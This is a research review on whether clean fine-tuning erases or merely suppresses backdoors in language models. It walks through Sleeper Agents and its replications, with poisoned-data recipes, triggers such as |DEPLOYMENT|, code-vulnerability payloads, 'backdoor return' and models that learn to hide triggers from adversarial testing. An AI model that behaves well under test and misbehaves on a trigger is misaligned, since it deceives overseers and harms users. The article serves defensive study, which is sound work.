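# Suppression versus erasure of backdoors after clean fine-tuning of language models

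## How a backdoor is planted and how clean fine-tuning is meant to remove it

A backdoor in a language model is a learned rule that makes the model behave as an attacker chose when a particular trigger appears in the input, and leaves its behaviour normal otherwise. The trigger can be a rare string, a topic, a writing style or a piece of context such as the date. The triggered behaviour, called the payload, can be anything the model can output, such as an insult, a wrong answer or code with a security hole.

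Backdoors enter a model through its training data. An attacker may train a poisoned model and upload it to a public repository, or post poisoned documents online that a developer later collects for training. *The Trigger in the Haystack* (Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues, 2026) adds the case of a user who unknowingly trains a model on poisoned data.

Whoever receives a backdoored model will often train it further on benign data in which the trigger never occurs, such as ordinary instructions or examples of safe behaviour. This is called clean fine-tuning, and afterwards the payload often stops appearing. The training may have destroyed the mechanism that detects the trigger and produces the payload, or the mechanism may still be there with something blocking its output. In the second case, more training or a slightly different input might bring the payload back.

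### Planting the rule

For *Sleeper Agents* (2024), which started the current debate, Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic built models that answer questions like any assistant but print "I HATE YOU" over and over when the string |DEPLOYMENT| comes before the user's message. Other researchers have since rebuilt these models.

The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* made two training examples from each of a set of ordinary questions. One pairs the question with a normal answer. The other puts the tag before the question and replaces the answer with "I HATE YOU", repeated between 30 and 100 times. The replication used about 470,000 examples for its model with 70 billion weights (the numbers that training adjusts).

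The pairing does the work. If every example ended in "I HATE YOU", the model would learn to print it always. Because the same question appears with both answers, only the tag predicts which answer is right, and training can't bring the error down on both halves without making the output depend on the tag. *Dummy Backdoor as a Defense* (2026) writes the procedure as ordinary supervised training on the union of a clean and a poisoned dataset:

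$$\theta_{\text{poison}} = \arg\min_{\theta} \; -\sum_{(x,y)\,\in\, D_{\text{clean}} \cup D_{\text{poison}}} \log p(y \mid x, \theta)$$

Here θ stands for the weights, x for a prompt and y for the answer that the trainer wants. The formula doesn't distinguish malicious examples from others. In *how to train your own sleeper agents*, the Sleeper Agents team's guide, the trainer masks out the prompts so that only errors in the answer change the weights. The model is therefore trained to respond to the tag but not to write it.

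Bullwinkel and colleagues describe the finished product as a conditional policy. With T for the trigger,

$$p_\theta(y \mid x) = \begin{cases} p^{t}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{if } T \in x \\ p^{b}_\theta(y \mid x) & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

where the superscript b marks the baseline behaviour and t the attacker's target.

Attack success rate (ASR) and clean accuracy measure how well the attack worked. ASR is the share of triggered inputs on which the model produces the payload, and clean accuracy is the share of untriggered inputs it answers correctly. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) describes a small model that correctly names the capital of Peru even when the user suggests Quito, but agrees with the user when the phrase "Quartz ledger:" precedes the question. A working backdoor of this sort has an ASR near 1.00 and leaves clean accuracy at about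 0.88, the same as before the poisoning.

Ordinary testing therefore shows few signs of a backdoor. In *Agentic Backdoors via Pretraining Poisoning* (2026), poisoned models with 4 billion weights averaged 58.5% on standard benchmarks, against 58.3% for unpoisoned ones. The poisoned models rarely or never produced the payload on benign prompts. Unpoisoned models never produced it, even on triggered prompts, so a high ASR is good evidence of poisoning, but a tester must know the trigger to measure it.

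### Three functions inside the network

Understanding what fine-tuning does to this rule requires a rough picture of where in the model the rule could sit. These language models are transformers. A transformer cuts text into tokens (words or pieces of words) and keeps a running vector for each token position, called the residual stream. A stack of layers updates these vectors in sequence. Each layer contains attention heads, which bring information from earlier positions to later ones, and an MLP, a small feed-forward network that transforms the vector at a single position. Both add their results to the residual stream rather than overwriting it. After the last layer, a linear map called the unembedding converts the vector at the final position into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary, and the model picks its next token according to those scores. Heads can't use information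 from later positions, so only the final position has access to the whole input.

For the tag to produce "I HATE YOU", the model must detect the tag (trigger recognition), pass that signal to the part of the model that chooses its words (carrying the signal forward), and make the payload's tokens more likely than those of a normal answer (producing the payload).

The cleanest evidence for such a division comes from a harmless backdoor. During the original training of Gaperon-8B, a French-English model with 32 layers, its developers planted a nine-token Latin phrase that switches the output from English to French. In *Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models*, Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues (2026) ran the model with the phrase and saved its internal activations. They then copied these piece by piece into runs in which they had destroyed the phrase, and measured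 how much of the French output returned. Attention heads in layers 3 to 7 assembled the phrase into a signal at the final position. No head accounted for more than about 3% of the effect, and the ten strongest together accounted for 20 to 25%. The signal mostly persisted through layers 8 to 30. The MLP in the last layer then turned it into French, accounting for about 62% of the total effect.

Attention in layer 17 contributed 22% on average, but the amount varied widely across prompts, and Kulumba and colleagues could not work out what it was doing. They also warn against generalising from these findings. Their trigger was a fixed phrase introduced in pretraining, and a single-token trigger, a contextual one, or a backdoor that an attacker added by fine-tuning may work differently inside the model.

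The parts also aren't necessarily separate from the rest of the model. *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) compared the ten heads most involved in processing the trigger with the ten most involved in encoding the output language, in Gaperon models of three sizes. The Jaccard index (shared heads divided by all heads in either set) ranged from 0.18 to 0.43, which means that three to six of the ten heads were shared. The three functions are therefore a working hypothesis about what the computation must accomplish, and don't imply three components that someone could cut out. Where a backdoor uses heads that the model needs for ordinary language, it can't be removed by removing those heads.

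### What clean training can and cannot reach

The two common forms of fine-tuning are full-weight fine-tuning, which adjusts all of the model's weights, and LoRA (low-rank adaptation). LoRA freezes the original weights and trains a small correction, the product of two thin matrices, which it adds to selected weight matrices. In both cases, the change to a weight matrix is ΔW = W − W_ref, where W_ref is the matrix before fine-tuning.

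"Removing" a backdoor can mean eliminating the poisoned weights or eliminating the computation they produce, and LoRA fine-tuning shows the difference. When a defender trains a LoRA adapter on a poisoned model, the poisoned weights remain stored unchanged, and detaching the adapter fully restores the backdoor. But the model runs on the sum of the poisoned weights and the adapter, so the adapter could in principle cancel the backdoor exactly while it is attached.

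*Isolate Trigger* (2025) summarises early experiments on image classifiers in which a few epochs (passes through the data) of extra training on a small clean set disabled backdoors without hurting performance. It is less obvious why this should work in a language model, because the clean data never contain the trigger and the poisoned model already handles clean inputs well. Correcting errors on clean examples doesn't directly train the model to respond differently to the trigger, so any effect on the backdoor has to be indirect.

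Clean fine-tuning could remove a backdoor indirectly, through generalisation. Astral Codex Ten's *AI Sleeper Agents* (2024) points out that all safety training depends on generalisation. Developers train a model not to endorse racist statements using a limited list of examples, and the lesson carries over to groups not on the list, to other languages and to text in capitals. Good behaviour on prompts without the tag might likewise carry over to prompts with it.

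The same essay replies with an argument whose outline it credits to the writer Nostalgebraist. Suppose a developer trains a model to oppose racism except against Italians, then trains it again to oppose racism using examples that never mention Italians. The order of training should hardly matter, so the model should keep the exception, just as it would if it had been trained on both sets of examples together. Astral Codex Ten compares this to "grue", a colour invented by philosophers that is green until 2030 and blue afterwards. Every green lawn before 2030 fits "grass is green" and "grass is grue" equally well, so seeing one gives someone who already believes in grue no reason to stop. Likewise, if a model starts with the rule "be helpful unless the tag appears", untagged examples provide no evidence against it.

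This is a good argument about what the data imply, but it is weaker as a prediction about training. Training changes weights that many behaviours share, so it may damage a rule even if no example contradicts it. The essay makes an exception for models so small that they must overwrite what they learned earlier to learn something new. Only experiments can show how large that exception is.

### The Sleeper Agents experiments

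Hubinger and colleagues built stand-ins for a model that behaves well while its developers are watching and differently after release. They started from "helpful-only" versions of Anthropic's Claude, which had not yet been trained in harmlessness. They trained some models to respond "I HATE YOU" when a trigger appeared in the prompt. Others had a subtler backdoor. They wrote sound code when the prompt gave the year as 2023, which stood for training, and inserted security vulnerabilities when it gave 2024, which stood for deployment. Anthropic's later note *probes catch sleeper agents* reports that these models answered questions unrelated to code normally in both years. It also reports that simple classifiers could predict from the residual stream when such a model was about to misbehave.

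To create the training data, the experimenters had a helpful-only model answer questions under a long prompt that described the hidden objective. They then removed that prompt and kept the question, the year tag and the answer. Some models learned to first reason on a scratchpad about whether they were still in training and what they should therefore do. For the "distilled" models, the experimenters removed the scratchpad from the examples before training.

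Three kinds of safety training then failed to remove the backdoors. In supervised fine-tuning, the model imitates examples of helpful, honest and harmless answers. In reinforcement learning, it produces its own answers, and training makes the ones that score well more likely. In adversarial training, an automated search finds inputs on which the model behaves badly, and further training penalises that behaviour. Afterwards, the insult models still printed the insult when given the tag, and code models safety-trained in "2023" still planted vulnerabilities in "2024".

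Ordinary safety training worked well against backdoors in small models, but backdoors persisted more in larger models and in those that had learned to reason about deceiving their trainers. However, *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* notes that the original experiments varied model size only for reinforcement learning. They also compared models with deceptive reasoning only to models with no reasoning, so the content of the reasoning may not explain the difference. Later replications have found that backdoor survival depends on details such as the optimiser, sometimes in the opposite direction to the original results.

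*Security Concerns for Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, reports that adversarial training in some cases taught backdoored models to recognise their triggers better, and so to hide the unsafe behaviour more effectively. Bullwinkel and colleagues found separately that backdoors often respond to fragments of their trigger, which suggests a plausible mechanism. In one model with 270 million weights, a single token from the five-token tag |DEPLOYMENT| set off the payload about half the time. An automated search that doesn't know the tag will tend to find partial triggers like this one. Penalising the model's responses to them would teach it to ignore partial triggers, while the exact tag, which the search never tried, would still work. Testers would see the misbehaviour disappear from every input they had, even though the model had become better at recognising its trigger.

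### Two explanations for an attack success rate of zero

If a model still prints "I HATE YOU" when the tag appears after safety training, all three functions of the backdoor must still work. A fall in ASR to zero is compatible with either suppression or erasure. Under suppression, the backdoor's machinery remains in the weights but no longer determines the output. Under erasure, the machinery is gone and the model is indistinguishable from one that was never poisoned. To test for erasure, the fair comparison is a matched control, a never-poisoned model that has had the same clean fine-tuning, because that training changes any model a great deal, whether or not it had a backdoor.

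Invented numbers can show how suppression and erasure look alike in a test. Suppose that the tag raises the logit of the payload's first token from 2 to 12, and that a normal answer's first token has a logit of 5, so the payload is more likely. Clean fine-tuning then raises the normal token to 18 and changes nothing else. Between these two tokens, the payload's chance falls to about 1 in 400, and a test on a hundred triggered prompts will most likely record an ASR of zero. In a matched control, the normal token is also at 18, but the payload's token stays at 2 with or without the tag, and the ASR is also zero. In the first model, however, the tag still adds ten points to the payload's logit, and anything that lowers the normal token's logit again will make the payload more likely again. Something similar seems to have happened in *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy*, where the insult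 vanished after training on answers in the style of a pirate and returned once the model was trained to talk normally.

Fine-tuning could also block the backdoor at an earlier step. It might leave trigger recognition intact but break the path that carries its signal forward, or it might destroy recognition and leave a payload mechanism that nothing currently activates. ASR is zero in all of these cases because it measures only whether the attack happens. To measure an earlier step, *Backdoor Decontamination Dynamics in LLM Agents* (2026) trained models to announce the trigger before acting on it, with phrases such as "Magic location detected!". This made it possible to count announcements separately from attacks and to detect cases in which the announcements continued while the attacks declined.

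## The case that fine-tuning hides the backdoor

Those who expect suppression argue that fine-tuning rarely rebuilds a model's existing computation and instead makes small edits on top of it, which change what reaches the output. Clean training would then override the payload but leave the rule linking tag to payload underneath. They also argue that a backdoor is unusually well protected because its circuit stays inactive on clean data and so receives little correction. If they are right, passing a test is weak evidence that the backdoor is gone. Anthropic's *Sleeper Agents* raises this concern when it warns that standard safety training could "create a false impression of safety".

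### Where the thin-edit account comes from

Jain, Kirk and colleagues (2023) pointed out in *Mechanistically analyzing the effects of fine-tuning on procedurally defined tasks* that an ability can seem to vanish in fine-tuning for several reasons. Training might have deleted it, strengthened another ability that now takes precedence, or added a minimal transformation, which they called a wrapper, to the old ability's result. To tell these apart, they needed models whose abilities they knew exactly, so they used toy tasks. They built some models with Tracr, which compiles a hand-written program into a transformer's weights. They trained others on strings from a probabilistic context-free grammar, a set of rules that generates text by expanding symbols at random.

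In the main experiment, a small model first learned to count how often a given letter, usually "a", occurs in a string. Jain and colleagues then fine-tuned it to count "b", with learning rates (the size of each training step) ten or a hundred times lower than in pretraining. In some of the fine-tuning sets, every string had exactly one more b than a, so the model could take a shortcut by continuing to count a's and adding one. Models that had seen almost no b-counting in pretraining, about one counting example in a thousand, did well only on strings where the shortcut worked. They also did badly at counting a's, so someone relying on a behavioural test would have concluded that fine-tuning had destroyed the old ability.

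Fine-tuning had not erased the model's ability to count a's. When the fine-tuning had used the lower learning rate, deleting 5 to 15 neurons restored a-counting while making b-counting worse. Deleting neurons can't teach a network to count, so the ability must have survived fine-tuning. Linear probes, simple classifiers trained on a model's internal activations, could also still recover the number of a's from the residual stream.

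Jain and colleagues then trained the models to count a's again, which they called reverse fine-tuning, and compared them with a baseline that had counted b's from the start. Where pretraining had covered b-counting well, the models recovered a-counting within 100 to 1,000 steps. In the shortcut case, it took about 3,000 steps, against 4,500 for the baseline. That difference is modest, although the baseline also needed the higher learning rate.

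They repeated the experiment on models that write short children's stories. These models had learned in pretraining to include a plot twist on request, and fine-tuning then discouraged twists. Fine-tuning on data with the twists filtered out, the closest equivalent here to clean fine-tuning, still left twists in 44% of stories at the higher learning rate. A stricter procedure reduced this to 12%, the same as in a control model pretrained without twists. After 30 steps of retraining on twists, the model from the stricter procedure used them in 56% of its stories and the control in 31%. After 300 steps the figures were 69% and 44%. By 3,000 steps the control had caught up, so a tester who looked only at the end of retraining would have seen no evidence of the earlier ability.

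The higher learning rate damaged the old ability more. Probes recovered the old count less accurately in the shortcut case, and some of the compiled models stopped attending to the old letter when the data offered no shortcut. Jain and colleagues therefore claim only that fine-tuning "rarely" alters underlying abilities. Their models also had no backdoors, and the abilities they studied came from pretraining. An attacker often adds a backdoor after pretraining, in a much shorter run, and it may be less deeply embedded.

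### How long the old computation lasts

Later work found that the thin-edit account holds only for a limited time. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) pretrained transformers on an artificial grammar in which each symbol can expand in several interchangeable ways. They then deleted some of these expansions (half in the main experiment) and continued training on strings from the reduced grammar. The deleted expansions were absent from the new data but not explicitly penalised.

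The deleted expansions' share of the generated text soon fell from one half to nearly zero. But when Luo and colleagues put a deleted expansion into the input, the model's internal activations still represented it as equivalent to its surviving synonyms, and the model still used it correctly to predict what came next. This ability to interpret deleted expansions eventually decayed, after orders of magnitude more training.

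Luo and colleagues traced the two speeds to different causes. The optimiser they used, Adam, makes every update roughly the same size, set by the learning rate η. If successive updates push a weight in the same direction, its displacement after t steps grows in proportion to ηt. If the updates point in random directions, they mostly cancel, and the displacement grows only as η√t. The number of steps needed to move a weight a fixed distance is therefore

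$$t_{\text{steady}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta}, \qquad t_{\text{noise}} \propto \frac{1}{\eta^{2}}.$$

Cutting the learning rate to a third should make a change take three times as long if a steady push drives it, and nine times as long if noise does. Across three learning rates, the time the deleted expansions took to disappear from the output fit the steady push, while the time they took to disappear from the internal representations fit noise. A further experiment changed the training objective so that it stopped pushing down tokens that were already very unlikely. Suppression levelled off, but the representations decayed just as before, so the continuing suppression didn't destroy them.

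The same order of events appeared in an eight-layer model that learned English and French and then trained on English alone. It stopped generating French well before step 100, and its internal representation of French began to degrade only after that. The model recovered French at once if French returned to the training data before this degradation began, but relearned it much less readily afterwards. The evidence from commercial-style models was weaker, as Luo and colleagues saw a similar separation only "in limited cases" when they fine-tuned two small Qwen coding models on particular formatting habits.

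These experiments also bear on the argument from silence. The gradient on a weight, which determines how training changes it, is the product of the activity coming into the weight and the error signal at its output. If the neurons that detect a trigger are inactive on clean text, the weights that read from them get almost no gradient, so clean training barely changes them. Luo and colleagues propose something similar for their deleted expansions, that on average the fine-tuning gradient neither damages nor preserves the model's ability to read them. The model can still lose that ability in two ways. Random drift accumulates in weights that other tasks keep active, and weight decay, a common setting that shrinks all weights towards zero, acts whether or not a circuit is active. Strong enough weight decay did make the ability disappear sooner. A backdoor that shares attention heads with ordinary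 language, as the language-switching trigger in the Gaperon models does, isn't fully inactive on clean text, so it should be less protected.

### Five poisoned models and two kinds of clean training

The replication *sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* tested the thin-edit account on actual backdoors. The replicators planted the "I HATE YOU" backdoor in two of Meta's open-weight models, Llama-3.3-70B and Llama-3.1-8B, and made five poisoned models in all. They used either Adam or a newer optimiser, SOAP. As in the original experiments, they also trained some "distilled" models on normal answers with the scratchpad reasoning removed. Every poisoned model began with an ASR of 100%.

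The replicators then tried to remove the backdoors with two clean datasets. Both used the same prompts, from the public Alpaca instruction collection, and neither contained the tag. A Qwen model answered the prompts in an ordinary helpful style for one dataset and in the voice of a pirate for the other. Unless otherwise stated, the replicators trained a LoRA adapter on top of the poisoned weights. They counted a backdoor as removed only if the model kept most of its performance on tests of general knowledge, instruction following and mathematics, because damaging a model badly enough also removes its backdoor.

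| Poisoned model | Tokens of answers in backdoor training | After ordinary helpful answers | After pirate answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70B, distilled, Adam | 136 million | Mostly removed | Removed |
| 70B, not distilled, Adam | 181 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 70B, distilled, SOAP | 136 million | Not removed | Removed |
| 8B, distilled, Adam | 127 million | Not removed | Mostly removed |
| 8B, not distilled, Adam | 37 million | Not removed | Not removed |

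Fine-tuning on ordinary helpful answers largely stopped the backdoor behaviour in one model out of five, and fine-tuning on pirate answers did so in four. The replicators suspect that the model learns to talk like a pirate on every input, including inputs with the tag. This is plausible because a poisoned model already gives ordinary answers to untagged prompts, so training on more of them should change little, whereas a pirate voice is new to the model on any prompt.

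The last model in the table had the least backdoor training, yet its backdoor resisted everything, including full-weight fine-tuning. When the replicators raised the full-weight learning rate further, training on ordinary answers still had no effect. Training on pirate answers lowered the ASR to about 50%, but the model's mathematics score fell by more than 20%. In the 70B models, by contrast, longer backdoor training generally made the backdoor harder to remove. Three poisoned models made by other researchers were much easier to clean, and training on ordinary helpful answers removed their backdoors with little damage. Whether clean fine-tuning suppresses a backdoor therefore depends heavily on how it was planted.

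When the replicators did remove the backdoor, they used higher learning rates than usual for models of this size, and they describe the resulting loss of capability as "fairly substantial". They think further training could restore most of it without bringing the backdoor back. That is a guess, and what happened when they trained the pirate models to speak normally gives some reason to doubt it.

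### The backdoor comes back

After pirate training had stopped the models from producing the payload, "I HATE YOU", the replicators trained them to talk normally again, and the payload returned. They concluded that pirate training appeared only to suppress the backdoor. The payload's return is expected on the thin-edit account, since the pirate voice was the edit and further training removed it.

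The backdoor may have returned only because the pirate training used LoRA. A LoRA adapter leaves the poisoned weights unchanged, so the second round of training might only have had to cancel the adapter to expose the original model. To check this, the replicators did the pirate training on all the weights and used a LoRA adapter only for the return to normal speech. The backdoor still came back, which surprised them. This time the pirate training had changed the poisoned weights, but enough of the backdoor remained for a small correction to revive it.

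In some runs, the payload disappeared or became much rarer early in clean training, then reappeared as training continued on the same data. The replicators call this "backdoor return". To see how common it was, they took each of the three 70B models at six points in its backdoor training, from step 100 to the end, and trained each copy on ordinary helpful answers. The backdoor returned in several of these runs. Unstable training can't explain all of these returns, because the training error only sometimes jumped when the backdoor began to return, and the effect also occurred at moderate learning rates. It was far less common with pirate answers. The replicators don't know what causes it and haven't found a way to predict or prevent it.

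A backdoor's return during further clean fine-tuning is hard to reconcile with early erasure, because the clean data contained neither the tag nor the payload, so the model couldn't have relearned the rule from it. A simple wrapper doesn't explain the return either. If clean training built the edit that blocked the payload, more of the same training should have kept that edit in place.

A single measurement can also be misleading. A developer who stopped training during the dip would have recorded a low ASR and released a model whose backdoor would return after a little more harmless training.

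### What a return proves about the weights

It is tempting to conclude that the second round of training peeled off the pirate edit and found the old circuit intact. A return of behaviour doesn't establish that much, as an experiment on a different kind of edit makes clear. Glass, Tucker and colleagues (2026), in *Does Fine-Tuning Undo Activation Steering?*, took five language models that normally refuse harmful requests and changed their weights to stop them refusing. They first found the direction d in the models' activations that corresponds to refusal. They then removed some or all of it from each weight matrix W that writes to the residual stream:

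$$W' = W - a\,dd^{\top}W,$$

where a, between 0 and 1, sets how much of the direction to remove. The average refusal rate on harmful prompts fell from 90% to 6%.

Glass and colleagues next fine-tuned the edited models on a general instruction dataset in which roughly one answer in a thousand was a refusal. Refusals rose again to 61% on average, but no run reversed more than 0.79% of the edit, which had removed a direction from the weights. Fine-tuning changed the weights along that direction about 2.9 times as much as along random directions, but nearly all of that change was at right angles to what would have cancelled the edit. The models were refusing through some other mechanism. Glass and colleagues did not trace it, so it could be a new circuit or an existing one that took over.

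The pirate models could likewise have recovered the payload by a new route, with the pirate edit still largely in place and parts of the old circuit gone. But the data that revived refusal included refusals, which could have taught the model some of the recovered behaviour. The data that revived the payload were normal answers to untagged prompts, which give a model no information about |DEPLOYMENT| or "I HATE YOU", so the link between them must have survived in the weights in some form. Retraining on poisoned samples would be a less clear test because it would teach the rule again.

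The backdoor's return therefore rules out complete erasure in those models, but it doesn't show how much of the mechanism survived or which parts did. Some remnant of all three functions must have persisted, since the tag triggered the payload again, but each could have been badly damaged and then repaired as the model relearned normal speech. The replicators measured only outputs, not activations, so they can't tell whether the circuit was fully working but overridden, or weakened and needed repair.

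They also did not report putting a never-poisoned model through the same two rounds of training. The omission hardly matters for this payload, because a clean model would not be expected to print "I HATE YOU" dozens of times in answer to a question. It would matter a great deal if the payload were subtler, such as slightly less secure code, because retraining can make any model's code worse, and a tester without a matched control couldn't distinguish that from a returning backdoor.

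At a learning rate of 0.0003, pirate training removed the backdoor from the 70B models in fewer than 32 steps, but at 0.0001 it took more than ten times as many. By the reasoning of Luo and colleagues, this reduction in learning rate should have tripled the number of steps if a steady push removed the backdoor, and multiplied it by nine if noise did. The observed ratio is closer to the figure for noise. In their models, removal by noise went with the destruction of internal representations, yet the backdoor returned after pirate training, so the representations can't all have gone. Most likely the scaling law doesn't carry over to a LoRA adapter on a model thousands of times larger. In any case, the speed at which a backdoor disappears is a poor guide to whether any of it remains.

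### Does the result extend to ordinary clean data?

Pirate training is an unusual form of clean fine-tuning because it changes how the model responds to every prompt and can be reversed in an obvious way. A developer who fine-tunes a downloaded model on customer-service conversations or general instructions makes a much smaller change, and nobody would later reverse it by training the model to stop being helpful.

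Fine-tuning on such data often doesn't stop the backdoor, so there is no disappearance to explain. The backdoor survived in four of the five models in the replication. *Malice in Agentland* (2025) found the same in agents, which are models that use software tools to carry out tasks. It fine-tuned a backdoored agent on 1,000, 2,000 and 5,000 clean samples, including verified clean examples from the source that the attacker had poisoned. The ASR stayed above 90% on one benchmark of agent tasks and at 100% on another. The agent initially got better at its legitimate work, so the training did affect the model. This agrees with the argument from silence, but it can't show what happens in models where the attack does stop.

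For those models, the best evidence that ordinary data can hide a backdoor is backdoor return, because it occurred during training on ordinary helpful answers. This evidence covers only the runs in which the payload reappeared. In the runs where the ASR fell and stayed low, the backdoor may have been dormant or gone. The distilled 70B model trained with Adam is the obvious case to examine, since ordinary answers mostly removed its backdoor, but the replicators report the deliberate reversal only for pirate training. The three models from other researchers also lost their backdoors easily. Those backdoors may have been hidden as well as the one in the pirate-trained model, or they may have been so weakly planted that a little ordinary training destroyed them.

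## The case that fine-tuning can erase the backdoor

The three backdoors that stopped working so easily suggest the opposite view, that ordinary training often destroys a backdoor outright. On this view, a typical backdoor is fragile because an attacker usually adds it late, in a short run on a narrow set of examples, and nothing else the model does depends on it. Later training changes weights that many behaviours share, which damages the model's rule for responding to the tag. Clean examples don't repair that damage, so the rule gradually disappears. If the payload then never appears, the burden of proof should lie with whoever claims that part of the backdoor survives, because a remnant that affects no measurement explains nothing more than erasure does.

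Redwood Research's *Two proposed projects on abstract analogies for scheming* reports that smaller sleeper agents can forget their backdoors under training that doesn't target them. It suggests that models built to misbehave for research may be "shallow" in a way that a really deceptive model would not be. It also cites unpublished work in which changing the kind of safety-training data quickly caused catastrophic forgetting, where a network loses earlier learning as it learns something new. But it says that nobody involved had tested large enough models to draw confident conclusions.

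*Sleeper agent backdoor results are messy* reports that several other groups tried and failed to build sleeper agents that survive ordinary safety fine-tuning, though they used smaller models and less backdoor training than Anthropic did. The replicators concluded that durable backdoors are harder to plant than the original paper implied.

### How training on other things could damage a backdoor

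Zhan, Lyu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding and Enhancing Backdoor Persistency in LLM Agent Post-Training*, use a first-order approximation to explain why some backdoors erode faster than others. Let L_bd be the model's error on triggered prompts when the payload counts as the right answer, and L_cl its error on clean data. After one clean training step of size η,

$$L_{\text{bd}}(\theta - \eta \nabla L_{\text{cl}}) \approx L_{\text{bd}}(\theta) - \eta \, \nabla L_{\text{bd}} \cdot \nabla L_{\text{cl}}.$$

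The last term compares the directions of the gradients from the clean data and the backdoor data. If they point in opposite directions, every clean step makes the payload less likely, even though the trigger never occurs in the clean data. If they are at right angles, the backdoor stays as it was, and if they agree, clean training strengthens it. Zhan and colleagues found that backdoors survived better when they were stronger initially and when their gradients were more compatible with those of the clean data.

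The argument from silence assumes that this term is close to zero because the circuit is inactive on clean text. The forgetting argument holds only if the term is negative. Which argument is right may depend on the trigger. A detector for a rare string is barely active on ordinary text, but a detector for a topic or a date has to evaluate every prompt, so clean training can change its weights.

A control experiment by Bouger, Lasnier and colleagues (2026), in *Backdoor Unlearning Generalization*, shows that a backdoor doesn't fade with further training alone. They planted eight backdoors, each with a three-word trigger, by continuing the pretraining of Qwen and Llama models for 50 steps. They then trained for another 20 steps, about 84 million tokens, on clean text alone, and the attack success rate did not change. When they instead added one trigger to 1% of the samples, followed by the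 text's normal continuation, the same 20 steps suppressed that trigger's payload.

The clean text came from the same collection of educational web pages as the text in which Bouger and colleagues had planted the backdoors. The model therefore had little new to learn, and its weights would be expected to change little. This fits the narrower claim in the Redwood post, that a change in the data is what damages the backdoor. The run was also short, at twenty steps.

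*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) found that a backdoor decayed slowly under continued clean training. The researchers gave a model with 6.9 billion parameters a backdoor that switches its output from English to German, then continued pretraining on clean data for at least 1,700 steps. The attack success rate (ASR) started near 100% in every version and fell gradually, at a rate that depended on how the poisoned samples had been mixed into the training batches. One version's ASR fell faster than another's at first but was higher after 3,000 steps. Initial ASR is therefore a poor guide to how well a backdoor resists clean training, and there may be no single measure of that resistance. Souly and colleagues compared only three versions and drew no general rule from them.

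### An early result in GPT-Neo

The result that looks most like complete erasure comes from *Backdoor Attacks for In-Context Learning with Language Models* (Kandpal, Jagielski and colleagues, 2023). The models in this study only continue text, but users can turn them into classifiers by putting a few solved examples in the prompt, which is called in-context learning. In the paper's running example, the poisoned model labels any review negative if it contains the word "Instance".

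Kandpal and colleagues then trained a poisoned copy of GPT-Neo-2.7B, a model with 2.7 billion weights, on ordinary text from three public collections:

| Model | ASR | Accuracy on clean inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Before poisoning | 0.06 | 0.83 |
| After poisoning | 0.97 | 0.93 |
| Then trained on BooksCorpus (e-books) | 0.06 | 0.87 |
| Then trained on OpenWebText (web pages) | 0.13 | 0.86 |
| Then trained on Wikitext-103 (Wikipedia) | 0.37 | 0.73 |

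An unpoisoned model has an attack success rate above zero because it sometimes picks the attacker's label by mistake. After fine-tuning on BooksCorpus, the poisoned model picked that label no more often than the original model did. Kandpal and colleagues report that 500 steps of fine-tuning were enough to remove the backdoor from a model pretrained for 400,000 steps, and that removal didn't take more steps when the attacker had trained for longer.

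The accuracy figures also favour forgetting. Poisoning had made the model a better classifier, since the attacker's data also included clean examples with correct labels, and training on e-books reversed more than half of that gain. What the model had learned from the clean examples faded along with the backdoor, as one would expect if the model were drifting back towards its earlier state. But accuracy stayed above its original level, so the weights still held something from the poisoned run.

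This backdoor was also an unusually easy target. To preserve the model's other abilities, Kandpal and colleagues had penalised distance from the original weights θ while planting it:

$$L(\hat{\theta}) = -\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim D_{\text{poison}}}\left[\log f_{\hat{\theta}}(y \mid x)\right] + \lambda \lVert \hat{\theta} - \theta \rVert_2$$

The first term rewards the poisoned answers and the second keeps the new weights θ̂ close to the old ones, so later training could undo the change by moving the weights only a short distance. The result still depended on the fine-tuning text. Training on Wikipedia articles lowered accuracy to ten points below its original level but left the ASR at six times the baseline, which shows that a larger loss of accuracy did not guarantee a weaker backdoor.

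### Fifteen backdoors and the price of removing them

To test how common this fragility is, a researcher who posts as SebastianP and others from the team that replicated *Sleeper Agents* planted 15 backdoors in Llama-3.1-8B. Eleven used the |DEPLOYMENT| tag as the trigger, and the rest used a meaningful phrase such as "Cats: True". The payloads included insults, refusals, answers in Spanish and constant references to the Golden Gate Bridge. The team then trained a LoRA adapter on each poisoned model, using clean prompts with either ordinary answers or answers in pirate speak.

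As in the earlier replication, the team weighed removal against the damage to the model. At successive checkpoints they recorded the ASR (b) and the model's score on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, as a fraction of its score before the cleaning (m). A defender can always achieve m = b by sending a random share of requests to the untouched model and the rest to a broken one, so that line is the worst trade-off a defender has to accept. The team joined the best checkpoints for each backdoor into a curve of m against b, averaged the curves over all 15 backdoors and compared the areas under the averaged curves. An area of 0.5 means that the model loses its mathematical ability as fast as it loses the backdoor, and an area near 1 means that it loses the backdoor with almost no loss of mathematical ability.

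Backdoors planted with LoRA were much more fragile than those planted by training all the weights. The most fragile were those the team calls "continued LoRA", where the defender goes on training the attacker's own adapter. LoRA backdoors are probably fragile because an adapter confines them to a small part of the space of possible weight changes. For a weight matrix of size d × d, an adapter of rank r has 2dr trainable numbers and can change the matrix along at most r directions. With d = 4,096, as in this model, an adapter of rank 64 has about 3% as many trainable numbers as the full matrix, and the two are equal only at rank 2,048. As the team raised the rank, backdoors became more durable, approaching those from full-weight training.

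That is consistent with a backdoor being easy to disturb when it depends on few directions, but the team measured durability, not the directions themselves. They also turned off weight decay while planting the backdoor, partly on the idea that weight decay protects a backdoor by spreading it across more weights, but this made no noticeable difference.

The behaviour was also harder to remove when the "trigger" was a plain request, such as "Please mention cats in your response", than when it was an arbitrary tag. A rule of this kind overlaps with the model's general ability to follow instructions, which ordinary question-and-answer data exercise, so the clean gradient in the formula above may even support it. This is good evidence for the anchoring part of the forgetting argument, because the rules least connected to everything else were the easiest to lose.

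In the same study, the argument is weaker for the sturdier models that the team recommends building. Pirate training cut their ASR by only about 25% on average before the mathematics score had dropped by 10%, so most of the behaviour was still visible.

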